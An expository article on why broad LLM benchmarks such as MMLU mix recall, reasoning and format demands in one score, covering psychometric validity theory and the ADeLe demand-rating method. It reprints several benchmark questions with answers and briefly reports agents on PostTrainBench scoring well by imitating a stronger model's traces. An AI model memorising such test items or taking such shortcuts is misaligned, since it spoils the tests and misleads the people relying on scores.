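# Minimising coupling between abilities in LLM benchmark design: why broad benchmarks such as MMLU can blur what a score measures

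## MMLU, and how one score comes to mix several abilities

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers usually report one percentage for each model. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. It is often hard to say what the percentage measures when a benchmark is broad, meaning that it pools questions from many subjects, though developers and customers both assume it measures something in particular. A right answer may depend on knowing a fact, reasoning from it, reading a long passage carefully or coping with the answer format, and improving at any of these can raise the score. The best-known broad benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding).

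### What is in MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law and virology. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Some subjects appear at more than one level. Psychology, for example, has high-school questions that resemble those on the Advanced Placement exam and professional questions taken from practice material for the psychologists' licensing exam.

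Every question has four options, one of them right, so a model that chose at random would score 25%, the test's guessing floor. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly from published exam results and partly by educated guess. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9%.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 by giving it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples and then the question. They took as its answer whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable. The aggregate score is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Their paper counts 14,079 questions in the test set, but the released version holds 14,042, according to EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a benchmark-running tool. The page lists 1,534 questions on professional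 law, 895 on moral scenarios and 100 on abstract algebra. A model that improves by ten points in professional law therefore gains more than one point on the aggregate, while the same improvement in abstract algebra adds less than a tenth of a point. These weights seem to reflect how many questions were freely available more than any judgement about how much each subject should count.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that they designed MMLU to measure the knowledge a model acquires during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from a vast body of text. They also write that high accuracy takes "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability", and their title describes the test as a measure of language understanding. A model could be better at one of these than at another. Readers of the score also describe it in different ways. Epoch AI's short reference page, *MMLU*, describes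 the benchmark as a common headline indicator of general knowledge, but Paquin and Jain (2026) write in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* that practitioners widely read it as a measure of general capability.

### What the questions demand

A few sample questions from Hendrycks and colleagues show how much the requirements vary. One from anatomy reads: "What is the embryological origin of the hyoid bone?" The answer is that this small bone in the neck comes from the second and third pharyngeal arches. Recalling this fact is enough to answer the question, and reasoning won't help someone who hasn't learned it.

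One of MMLU's high-school mathematics questions tests mostly reasoning, because it requires no knowledge beyond simple arithmetic and the length of a minute. At a dance, a red light blinks every two seconds, a yellow one every three and a blue one every five, and the task is to find how many times all three blink together in seven minutes, counting the very beginning and the very end. They coincide every 30 seconds, and seven minutes contain 14 such intervals, so counting both ends gives 15. The usual wrong answer, 14, comes from a reasoning error, which is to count the intervals instead of the blinks.

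A question from college biology requires both knowledge and calculation. In a population in Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, one person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele, a gene variant that takes effect only in people who inherit two copies. The solver must find the proportion of people who carry the allele but are not likely to develop the cancer. This requires knowing that, if the allele's frequency is *q*, the equilibrium implies that *q*² of people have two copies and 2*q*(1 − *q*) have exactly one. Since *q*² is 1/400, *q* is 1/20, and the answer is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400. The wrong options are 1/400, which is *q*², 20/400, which is *q*, and 19/400, which results from leaving out the 2. A model may choose 19/400 by guessing without knowledge of the formula or by making a slip while using it, and it scores zero on the question either way.

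MMLU scores also depend on reading ability and question format. The sample question in high-school European history follows a long extract from the Act of Supremacy of 1534, written in the legal English of the time. EvalScope's prompts for that subject average 13,421 characters, including solved examples, compared with 1,052 for world religions. In the moral scenarios questions, the model reads two short stories and judges in which of them the narrator does something clearly wrong, choosing from paired options such as "Wrong, Not wrong". Hendrycks and colleagues remark that this format substantially hurt the performance of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model they tested alongside GPT-3. A poor result on these 895 questions may therefore have little to do with moral judgement.

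A *demand* is something a question requires of whoever answers it, such as a fact, an inference or a given answer format. An *ability* is a property of a model that researchers infer from its answers and expect to hold beyond the questions asked. If a model does well on the hyoid bone question and a hundred others like it, researchers might infer that it has a large store of anatomical facts, and so expect it to do well on anatomy questions it has not yet been given.

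*Coupling* means that one score depends on several abilities, so a change in any of them changes the score. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, has two related terms. Multidimensionality means that the answers to a test depend on more than one ability. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences between scores that come from something other than the ability of interest, such as trouble with an answer layout. This second term applies only once someone has specified the ability of interest.

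*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes failures of validity as discrepancies between what an instrument is intended to measure and what it actually measures. Validity therefore depends on the claim as much as on the questions. MMLU's 14,042 questions might be a good measure of how well a model does on academic exams and a poor measure of how well it reasons. Breadth is acceptable in a test of exam performance, but it becomes a fault when people read the average score as a measure of reasoning.

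### Mixing between questions and within a question

Coupling can arise in two ways. Mixing between questions occurs when the score averages questions that test mainly recall, such as the one about the hyoid bone, with questions that test mainly reasoning, such as the one about the blinking lights. Mixing within a question occurs when a single question requires both, as the one about the allele does. The two need different remedies, but the aggregate score alone isn't enough to tell which is present.

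Suppose model A recalls the fact a question needs 90% of the time and reasons correctly 60% of the time, while model B recalls the fact 60% of the time and reasons correctly 90% of the time. Assume also that success at recall is independent of success at reasoning, and that a model that fails at something the question needs guesses at random among the four options.

If every question needs both abilities, model A can answer 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of them without guessing. It guesses on the other 46% and gets a quarter of those right, which adds 11.5 points for a total of 65.5%. Model B gets the same score because its calculation only swaps the two factors.

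Now suppose that half the questions need only recall and half need only reasoning. Model A answers 90% of the recall questions correctly without guessing and gets a quarter of the rest right by guessing, so it scores 92.5% on recall. On the reasoning questions, it answers 60% correctly without guessing and again guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, so it scores 70%. Its average is 81.25%. Model B again has the same average, but it scores 70% on recall and 92.5% on reasoning.

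| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Has the needed fact | 90% | 60% |
| Reasons correctly | 60% | 90% |
| **Every question needs both:** aggregate score | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| **Half recall, half reasoning:** aggregate score | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| Subscore on recall questions | 92.5% | 70% |
| Subscore on reasoning questions | 70% | 92.5% |

Subscores are thus enough to undo mixing between questions, provided the questions are sorted correctly. If every question needs both abilities equally, sorting can't separate model A from model B, because both have an expected score of 65.5% on any subset. The questions themselves have to change. For example, if the test printed the needed fact beside each question, A would score 70% and B 92.5%.

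Mixing abilities within a question also distorts how large an improvement appears. The expected score on questions that need both a fact and reasoning is 0.25 + 0.75 × *f* × *r*, where *f* is the chance of having the fact and *r* is the chance of reasoning correctly. If *r* rises by ten percentage points for each model, model A's score rises by 6.75 points and model B's by only 4.5, because A has the needed fact more often. On the test that is half recall and half reasoning, the same improvement adds 3.75 points to either model's aggregate score.

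When different questions test different abilities, the overall score also depends on how many questions test each one. Models A and B tied at 81.25% because half the questions tested reasoning and half tested recall. Paquin and Jain count 3,153 MMLU questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 in everything else. If the STEM questions needed only reasoning and the others only recall, model A would score 87.4% on MMLU and model B 75.1%, a twelve-point lead due entirely to the proportion of each kind of question.

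MMLU's subject groups do not cleanly separate recall from reasoning. Paquin and Jain, who conclude from a statistical audit that the MMLU average mainly reflects factual retrieval, point out that college biology is in the STEM group but requires a good deal of recall, while formal logic is outside it but requires chains of inference. MMLU's subscores are of limited use for separating these abilities because they group questions by topic, and a topic can contain questions of every kind.

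Hendrycks and colleagues examined each subject separately and recommended the test as a way to find a model's blind spots. GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were STEM subjects that rely on mathematics or calculation. They guessed that GPT-3 picks up declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) more readily than procedural knowledge (knowing how to do it). The subject scores could not settle this, because a model could score 29.9% in elementary mathematics, as GPT-3 did, whether it had never learned the order of operations or had learned it but could not apply it. They therefore tried two further prompts. GPT-3 correctly spelled out PEMDAS, the school mnemonic for the order of operations, but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Two prompts are only anecdotal evidence, but the comparison is the right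 sort because one prompt tests knowledge of the rule and the other tests its use.

### Why the problem outlives MMLU

MMLU is no longer very informative about the best models. They now meet or exceed its human baseline, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Faulty questions also make small differences between top scores harder to interpret. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* cites an audit that estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors.

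MMLU-Pro, the best-known successor, was partly a response to the mixture of recall and reasoning in MMLU, which its makers called "mostly knowledge-driven". As Wolfe recounts, they removed 5,886 questions that most of a panel of eight models answered correctly, added harder ones from other sources, and raised the number of options from four to ten. Stanford HAI reports that by early 2026 the top 15 models all scored above 87% on this test too, with the best at 91.2%.

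Ten options lower the guessing floor to 10%, which removes some noise. They still don't distinguish models A and B, which would now each score 58.6% on questions that need both abilities. Harder questions may even make the mixing worse in one respect. A difficult physics problem usually takes more reasoning than a question about a definition, but it still requires knowing the formula. If the problem replaces the definition question, abilities that were mixed across questions become mixed within a single question, where subscores cannot separate them.

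Many people now look at composite indices, which average several benchmarks. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, explains how one widely quoted index works. The company lists MMLU-Pro among its legacy evaluations, and version 5.0 of its index is a weighted average of nine others in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The index contains both kinds of mixing. One component, HLE-Diamond, consists of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions but enters the index as a single figure with a weight of 10%. The questions are labelled by type, so anyone with the separate results could separate the two scores, to the extent that the labels are right. Another component, FrontierCode 2.0, has a weight of 15% and asks for changes to real software projects. A model that fails any blocking check gets zero for the task.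 The model must presumably understand the request, find its way around unfamiliar code and write a correct change, and a zero does not show which of these went wrong. Artificial Analysis offers the index as a synthesis for comparing models and says that it may not suit every use. It may be enough for a customer who wants a rough ranking, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know what has improved.

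### Where the argument comes from

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether one number can represent mental ability. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence, *g*, meant to explain performance on very different mental tests. In 1938 L. L. Thurstone argued instead for several separable primary abilities, which he identified using factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden dimensions behind many correlated scores. Paquin and Jain connect doubts about MMLU's average score to this debate. There is some support for Spearman's view in language models too, since a model that is strong in one ability tends to be strong in others.

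In machine learning, the argument took shape in 2021, before MMLU had become its main target, with *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* by Raji, Bender and colleagues. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything. The paper examines ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of English language tasks whose makers presented them as measures of general language understanding. Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that if these benchmarks tested a general ability, one would expect some theory of that ability to have guided the choice of tasks. Instead, GLUE's makers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. MMLU was assembled in much the same way, from questions that were freely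 available online.

Raji and colleagues also found coupling in GLUE and SuperGLUE, though they do not use the word. Both benchmarks treat competence in English and knowledge of the world as one problem. Linguistic knowledge is fairly self-contained, and a system can reuse it on new texts, whereas world knowledge is open-ended. A higher score could come from an improvement in either, but only better linguistic knowledge would give much reason to expect success on texts about unfamiliar subjects.

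Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, made a similar point more sympathetically. The first of their four criteria for a good benchmark is validity, which means that if one system clearly beats another on the benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. They observe that ordinary text is often a poor test of language understanding. When a system has to fill in a missing word or work out whom a pronoun refers to, a single question can mix linguistic skill with factual knowledge, and the knowledge can affect the result more than the skill does.

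The two papers disagree about the remedy. Raji and colleagues think that no dataset can measure a general ability, however many tasks it includes, and that benchmarks should keep to concrete, well-scoped tasks. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) similarly argues that such benchmarks cannot characterise broader capabilities even when combined, but concedes that claims of generality are hard to disprove conclusively. Bowman and Dahl want to keep broad tests of language understanding and repair them. They insist that a test used to support a broad claim must cover the full range of skills involved, and that questions written by experts tend to favour whatever the experts already study. They also admit to knowing of "no simple test" that would show whether a benchmark is a valid measure of a model's ability.

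## Stating the ability and listing what else the task demands

Bowman and Dahl admit that no simple test will show whether a finished benchmark is valid, so much depends on what the designer decides before writing any questions. The designer first has to define the ability narrowly enough to rule out some plausible questions. "Legal reasoning" is too broad, because almost any law exam question could pass as a test of it, including one about which court decided a famous case.

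Suppose the designer instead defines *rule application* as the ability to work out what a legal rule, supplied in the test, implies for facts the model has not met before. A question about the name of a case no longer qualifies because there is no rule to apply. A question that repeats the facts of a textbook case doesn't qualify either, because the model may remember the outcome. The definition also leaves out interpreting a vague statute and arguing that a rule is unjust, which many lawyers would count as legal reasoning. A designer who wants to measure those skills needs another definition, and probably another test.

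Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which set out the idea of construct validity, show that people who define a trait differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the first that it does not. They also show how a definition affects whether a correlation counts against a test. Suppose a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, here 16%. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the definition let creativity draw on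 knowledge, the same correlation would not count against the test.

### The demands of one law question

Here is a draft question in the style of MMLU's professional law set:

> Apply the common law of contract. On Monday Ana posts a letter to Ben offering to sell him her piano. On Tuesday she posts a second letter withdrawing the offer. The offer reaches Ben on Wednesday, and on Thursday he posts a letter accepting it. The withdrawal reaches Ben on Friday, and the acceptance reaches Ana on Saturday. Do Ana and Ben have a contract?
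>
> A. Yes, because the acceptance took effect before the withdrawal did.
> B. No, because Ana posted the withdrawal before Ben posted the acceptance.
> C. No, because the withdrawal reached Ben before the acceptance reached Ana.
> D. Yes, because Ana could not withdraw the offer once it had reached Ben.

The answer is A. At common law a posted acceptance normally takes effect when the sender posts it, but a withdrawal takes effect only when it arrives. Ben's acceptance therefore counts from Thursday and Ana's withdrawal from Friday, which is too late.

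The designer can list the demands by solving the question on paper and writing down everything used at each step. The wrong options help, because each should correspond to a particular mistake. Someone who uses the posting date for both letters will choose B, and someone who uses the arrival date for both will choose C. A false belief about one rule is enough to cause either mistake, even if the person's reasoning is sound.

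It also helps to imagine someone who has the intended ability in full but lacks one other thing, such as a German lawyer who is expert at applying rules but doesn't know the common law. German law ordinarily binds people to their offers once the offers have arrived, so a lawyer who fell back on German rules would apply them perfectly and choose D. That answer would be marked wrong because the lawyer didn't know the common law, even though the question was meant to test rule application.

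Trying the question out can reveal demands that the designer missed. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching how people work through a test. They point out that if many errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the question, a low score means something different. They cite a study which found that the Relative Movement Test, a US Navy aptitude test, involved both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

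The designer then sorts the listed demands into those that are part of the ability, those that come from the question but that the designer did not intend, and those that come from the scoring. The table sorts the piano question's demands twice, because the result depends on how the designer defines the ability.

| Demand | If the ability is applying given rules | If the ability is knowledge of contract law |
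|---|---|---|
| Match each letter to the rule that governs it | Part of the ability | Needed but unintended |
| Work out the day on which each letter takes effect | Part of the ability | Needed but unintended |
| Compare the days and draw the conclusion | Part of the ability | Needed but unintended |
| Know that a posted acceptance takes effect on posting | Needed but unintended | Part of the ability |
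| Know that a withdrawal takes effect on arrival | Needed but unintended | Part of the ability |
| Know that people can withdraw an offer until an acceptance takes effect | Needed but unintended | Part of the ability |
| Read the English and keep three letters and six dates apart | Needed but unintended | Needed but unintended |
| Choose an option whose reason is right as well as its verdict | Created by the scoring | Created by the scoring |
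| Reply with one letter that the scoring program can read | Created by the scoring | Created by the scoring |

Some of these placements are open to argument. Real disputes involve many dates, so a designer could reasonably count keeping them apart as part of applying a rule. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". His example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which looks irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but which the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics counted as part of a broader ability called mathematical power. Such cases can't be settled by inspecting the question, so the designer has to decide and record the decision for readers who may disagree with it.

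A list of demands can also leave out features that make a question too easy. Messick distinguishes irrelevant difficulty, such as a heavy reading load in a test of subject knowledge, from irrelevant easiness, such as a clue in the format or a passage that some test-takers already know. The piano question has both kinds of easiness. A model that has worked out only that there is a contract can guess between A and D and be right half the time. Options B and C mirror each other, which might lead a model to discard both without using any law. The facts are also close to those of *Byrne v Van Tienhoven*, an 1880 English case that many contract textbooks discuss, so a model could recall the result.

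The draft therefore fails the designer's own definition of rule application, because it does not supply the rules and its facts are not new. Printing the three rules above the question and inventing a less familiar sequence of events would fix most of this. The designer could instead keep the question and present it as a test of contract law knowledge, although it should then require less tracking of dates. Some demands, such as reading, will remain in any version. These call for a control task, a companion test that keeps the unwanted demands but does not require the ability of interest. The list shows only which demands are present, so how heavy each one is must be rated separately.

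### What 445 benchmarks define and separate

Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how benchmark designers handle these decisions in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 experts checked these by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, one expert answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure (the "phenomenon"), its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

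According to the review, 78.2% of the papers define the phenomenon, though roughly half of the definitions concern something contested, such as harmlessness. The phenomenon is a composite of several sub-abilities in 61.2% of the benchmarks and a single whole in 36.5%. "Agentic capabilities", for example, include recognising what a user wants and producing structured output. The experts recorded that 261 benchmarks measure the parts separately and 46 do not. The question did not apply to most of the rest.

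The last result seems to suggest that designers usually isolate the parts, but a benchmark could have received a yes just for reporting subscores. A subscore, such as an MMLU subject score, isolates an ability only if its questions do not also depend on other abilities. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that, under the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, developers who report a single total score should provide evidence that the questions behave as a coherent set.

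All these percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers and agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether the phenomenon had a definition. That agreement scores 0.073 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed 58.5% of the time on whether the phenomenon was a composite and 61% of the time on whether the authors measured its parts separately. If two experts disagree about whether a paper defines its phenomenon, any definition it contains is unlikely to rule out many questions.

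Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". In their checklist, they advise designers to control for unrelated tasks, assess how much format requirements affect the results, and check any program that extracts answers from a model's output. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 21.1% require structured output such as JSON at least some of the time, and producing it can be a challenge in itself. If questions need background knowledge that the benchmark isn't meant to measure, they advise testing that knowledge directly and adjusting the scores. They also accept that combining several measures of one concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

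Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems whose creators present it as a probe of informal reasoning. The creators attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would like to know how much each contributes. The problems also require arithmetic. The creators gave their own model a calculator, but another laboratory might not, and the scores would then differ for a reason other than the models' reasoning ability. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, which would remove the need for arithmetic without changing the problems.

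### Three ways to justify the step from score to ability

Even a careful list of demands doesn't show that the score measures the ability. Suppose a model gets 90% on 500 repaired versions of the piano question, and its developer says it is good at applying legal rules. The claim covers rules and facts that were not in the test, so it needs justification beyond the score. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what that justification could be.

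Cronbach and Meehl's account relies on a *nomological network*, a system of laws that connects an ability to other abilities and to things people can observe. A designer who follows it has to predict that scores on the piano questions will rise and fall with scores on an independently built test of the same ability, perhaps one about tax rules, and will have little relation to scores on something that is separate in the theory. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety, which correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers. The test has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, so it is fairly safe to reject the rival idea that it measures academic ambition.

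*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that scores on related benchmarks must agree with one another and also be distinct from scores on other things. Unless both hold, researchers might see a model solve mathematical problems but have no grounds to treat mathematical reasoning as a separate ability.

In Messick's account, which the measurement theorist Michael Kane later refined, validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, which must be supported by an argument, and not to the test alone. A heavy reading load does no harm if an employer uses the score to predict performance in a job that involves both reading and subject knowledge, but it does if the employer treats the same score as a measure of subject knowledge. The testing profession's official definition of validity also combines interpretation with use, which Shepard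 (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, describes as progress after a century of disagreement. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the definition merges two incompatible concerns, since evidence about what a score means is different from a defence of how people use it.

The third account is causal. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want validation research to study the process that leads from the attribute to the answer rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

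Freiesleben prefers the network account. The causal account requires someone to show that a model really has an internal attribute of reasoning, and research into the insides of models has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. The argument-based account doesn't require this, but it gives a designer little help in saying what reasoning is, and Kane accepts that theoretical abilities usually need a network behind them. The network account is also practical for LLMs, because researchers can easily run one model on dozens of benchmarks, whereas psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests.

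Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks such as completing sequences under broad abilities such as reasoning. On this theory, reasoning scores should correlate with working memory scores, so a model that did very well on one and very badly on the other would signal a problem. The problem could lie in either benchmark or in the theory, which describes people and may not fit language models. Freiesleben acknowledges this and would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

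A defender of the argument-based account could reply that many users don't need a theory of reasoning. A law firm choosing a model to sort letters needs evidence that the score predicts how well the model will sort them, and a doubtful theory borrowed from human psychology adds little to that evidence. Freiesleben allows for this approach, particularly when the legal and ethical consequences of scores are at issue.

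A more serious reply from the causal account, at least for coupling, is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size," as Borsboom and colleagues write in a line Freiesleben quotes. Freiesleben answers that a causal structure would produce correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. But coupling is a claim about causes. If knowledge of law and skill in applying it always improve together across models, both will correlate with the piano scores, and the correlations may not reveal whether the questions depend on one or both. It would be more informative to print the rules in half of the questions and compare the results. This experiment can show that missing knowledge was lowering the score, but not that rule application exists inside the model as a distinct attribute. A designer can use the network to decide what the ability's name should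 imply, and experiments on the questions to find out what else affects the score.

### When only the task matters

Stating the ability and listing the task's other demands is necessary only if someone intends to draw a conclusion about an ability. Cronbach and Meehl observe that when a test is a sample of the work itself, the behaviour in it may be an end in itself. In AI, this is the distinction between task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation, which *AI Evaluation* (2014) drew before large language models. Task-oriented evaluation estimates how well a system does a particular job, while ability-oriented evaluation estimates something that should carry over to other jobs, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports José Hernández-Orallo's view that the first suits specialised systems and the second general ones.

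Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, use MMLU as their example of an ability-oriented evaluation. People who run MMLU assume that its questions require abilities that other tasks also need, and that the score measures those abilities. They seldom care about the multiple-choice questions themselves. Krumdick and colleagues propose judging such evaluations by how well they predict results on unseen tasks. Using data from 65 models, they predicted scores on 112 held-out tasks with an average error below seven percentage points after seeing a model answer only 16 questions. This supports the idea that something carries over between tasks, but it does not identify what. Their statistical method gives a large role to a single general factor, so a good estimate of a model's overall strength could account for much of the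 success.

The two aims also treat failures and the mix of questions differently. *Just aware enough* cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, by which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". A model that solves the piano question but replies with a paragraph that the scoring program can't read may well have the ability. But if its job is to pass a single letter to another program, it has failed at the task. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that a reported ability should stay the same when the test contains more hard questions, whereas a plain success rate will fall.

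Coupling does no harm when the test has the same mixture of demands as the work and the user only wants to know how often the model succeeds. It can mislead when the work changes. In the earlier example, model A is stronger at recall and model B at reasoning. If a firm asks them legal questions without supplying the rules or any answer options, they succeed equally often, and the firm can reasonably treat them as equals. If the firm later attaches the relevant rules to every question, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 90%. The original test accurately measured performance on the original job, but the firm could not have predicted from the scores that a small change in the job would separate the two models.

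### What a benchmark's name promises

Readers usually see a benchmark's name before its definition, and may never see the definition. The blogger shash42 observes in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that designers often name benchmarks after the capability they hope to measure, and that a score of 90% rarely means success on 90% of the tasks the name suggests. One reason is that designers choose tasks that are easy to collect and check automatically, and these may cover only a small part of the capability. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation. A benchmark that leaves out much of an ability can also suffer from coupling, if its tasks also make demands unrelated to that ability.

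Another reason is that there may be an easier way to score well. shash42 reports that at least half of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark meant to test models on images and text together, can be answered correctly without the image. A newer example is PostTrainBench, which gives AI agents ten hours on one processor to improve small language models. People interpret it as a measure of progress towards automated AI research, but in most runs, the two best agents find a stronger model's reasoning traces and train the small model to imitate them. That is a useful skill, but it can't help a developer whose model is already the strongest.

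As a test, shash42 recommends imagining that a model is trained on many similar questions until it scores 90%, then considering what it still could not do. A model trained on 500 variations of the piano question might learn little more than to compare the posting date of one letter with the arrival date of another, and could still be very bad at reading a statute. "Contracts by Post" would be a fairer name for that set than "Legal Reasoning Benchmark". To justify the broader name, the designer would have to include questions on many more kinds of rule.

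A modest name does not always stop people from reading too much into a benchmark's scores. GSM8K stands for "Grade School Math", and Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They have reservations about interpreting its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

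## Checking a benchmark by rating what each question demands

A designer who lists the demands of the piano question still doesn't know how difficult each one is. Knowing when a posted acceptance takes effect might be too hard for most models or for hardly any, and so might keeping six dates apart. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues; preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026) describes ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method for rating such demands numerically. ADeLe rates every question on the same 18 scales, whatever its subject, so a designer can compare a law question with a chemistry question, or one benchmark with another.

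| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; judging what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences (including medicine, law and engineering); formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
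| Extraneous demands | Atypicality; volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has already appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to finish. It is on the list because a designer can make a test harder just by making it longer. A model that gets a simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though each is no harder than the first. A further rating, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

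Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for a question that doesn't make that demand at all, to 5+. As a rule of thumb, a question belongs at level 3 if it would take a group of about 1,000 people to be 95% sure that at least one could answer it, and at level 4 if it would take 10,000. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. Using the same rule for every scale is meant to make a 4 on one comparable with a 4 on another. But the ratings come from reading the question, not from testing it on groups of that size.

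Each scale has a written rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for each. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one rubric and one question at a time, and told it to reason step by step before choosing a level. One question, about a 58-year-old man, received 5 for applied science knowledge, 4 for natural science knowledge, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

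They did this for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which took 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so doing the same work by hand would take at least 2,900 hours. Most of the benchmarks come from papers at leading conferences in 2024, and Zhou and colleagues left out any on which models at GPT-4's level already scored 75% or more. MMLU is not among the 20, but MMLU-Pro supplies 5,431 questions, a third of the total.

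### Do the ratings mean anything?

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues took 50 questions for each scale, 900 in all, and had three people rate each one. The raters then discussed every question on which they differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. The measure of agreement, *r*<sub>WG</sub>, compares the spread of the ratings with that of random ratings. It is 1 when the ratings are identical and 0 when they are no closer than chance, and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. The raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 before their discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 and was lowest, at 0.75, for applied science knowledge.

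These figures show less agreement than they seem to. The usual formula is 1 − *s*²/*σ*², where *s*² is the variance of the actual ratings and *σ*² is the variance of random ones, about 2.92 on a six-level scale. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives 0.83. An average of 0.86 is therefore compatible with many one-level disagreements, and a few disagreements were much larger. The human raters gave a question about the results of fertilisation 0 for applied science knowledge and GPT-4o gave it 4, perhaps because the humans classed it as natural science and GPT-4o classed it as medicine. The five raters also co-wrote the paper, so we don't yet know whether other people would read the rubrics in the same way.

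For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues checked whether a language model misjudges the demands of questions it can't answer, and found little sign of it. The gap between GPT-4o's rating and the human one has an average correlation of −0.06 with GPT-4o's failure on the question, although the figure varies from −0.35 to 0.38 between scales. Ratings from other models also correlated with the human ones, at an average of 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model. The method evidently doesn't depend on GPT-4o in particular, though models trained on similar text could share the same mistakes.

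### Specificity and sensitivity

The ratings give each benchmark a demand profile, which shows how many of its questions fall at each level of each scale. A designer can use the profile to check the benchmark's *specificity* and *sensitivity*. Specificity is the extent to which the questions demand only the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A test of logical reasoning lacks it if many of its questions also require advanced chemistry. Sensitivity is how well the questions cover the full range of difficulty in that ability. If all the questions sit at level 3 for logical reasoning, two models that are both far above that level will get nearly everything right, so the test will barely distinguish them.

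Some unintended demands, such as reading, will always remain, but they hardly affect scores if they are light enough for every model under test to meet. This is true of level 1 reading for recent models, but level 4 reading might explain many of their failures.

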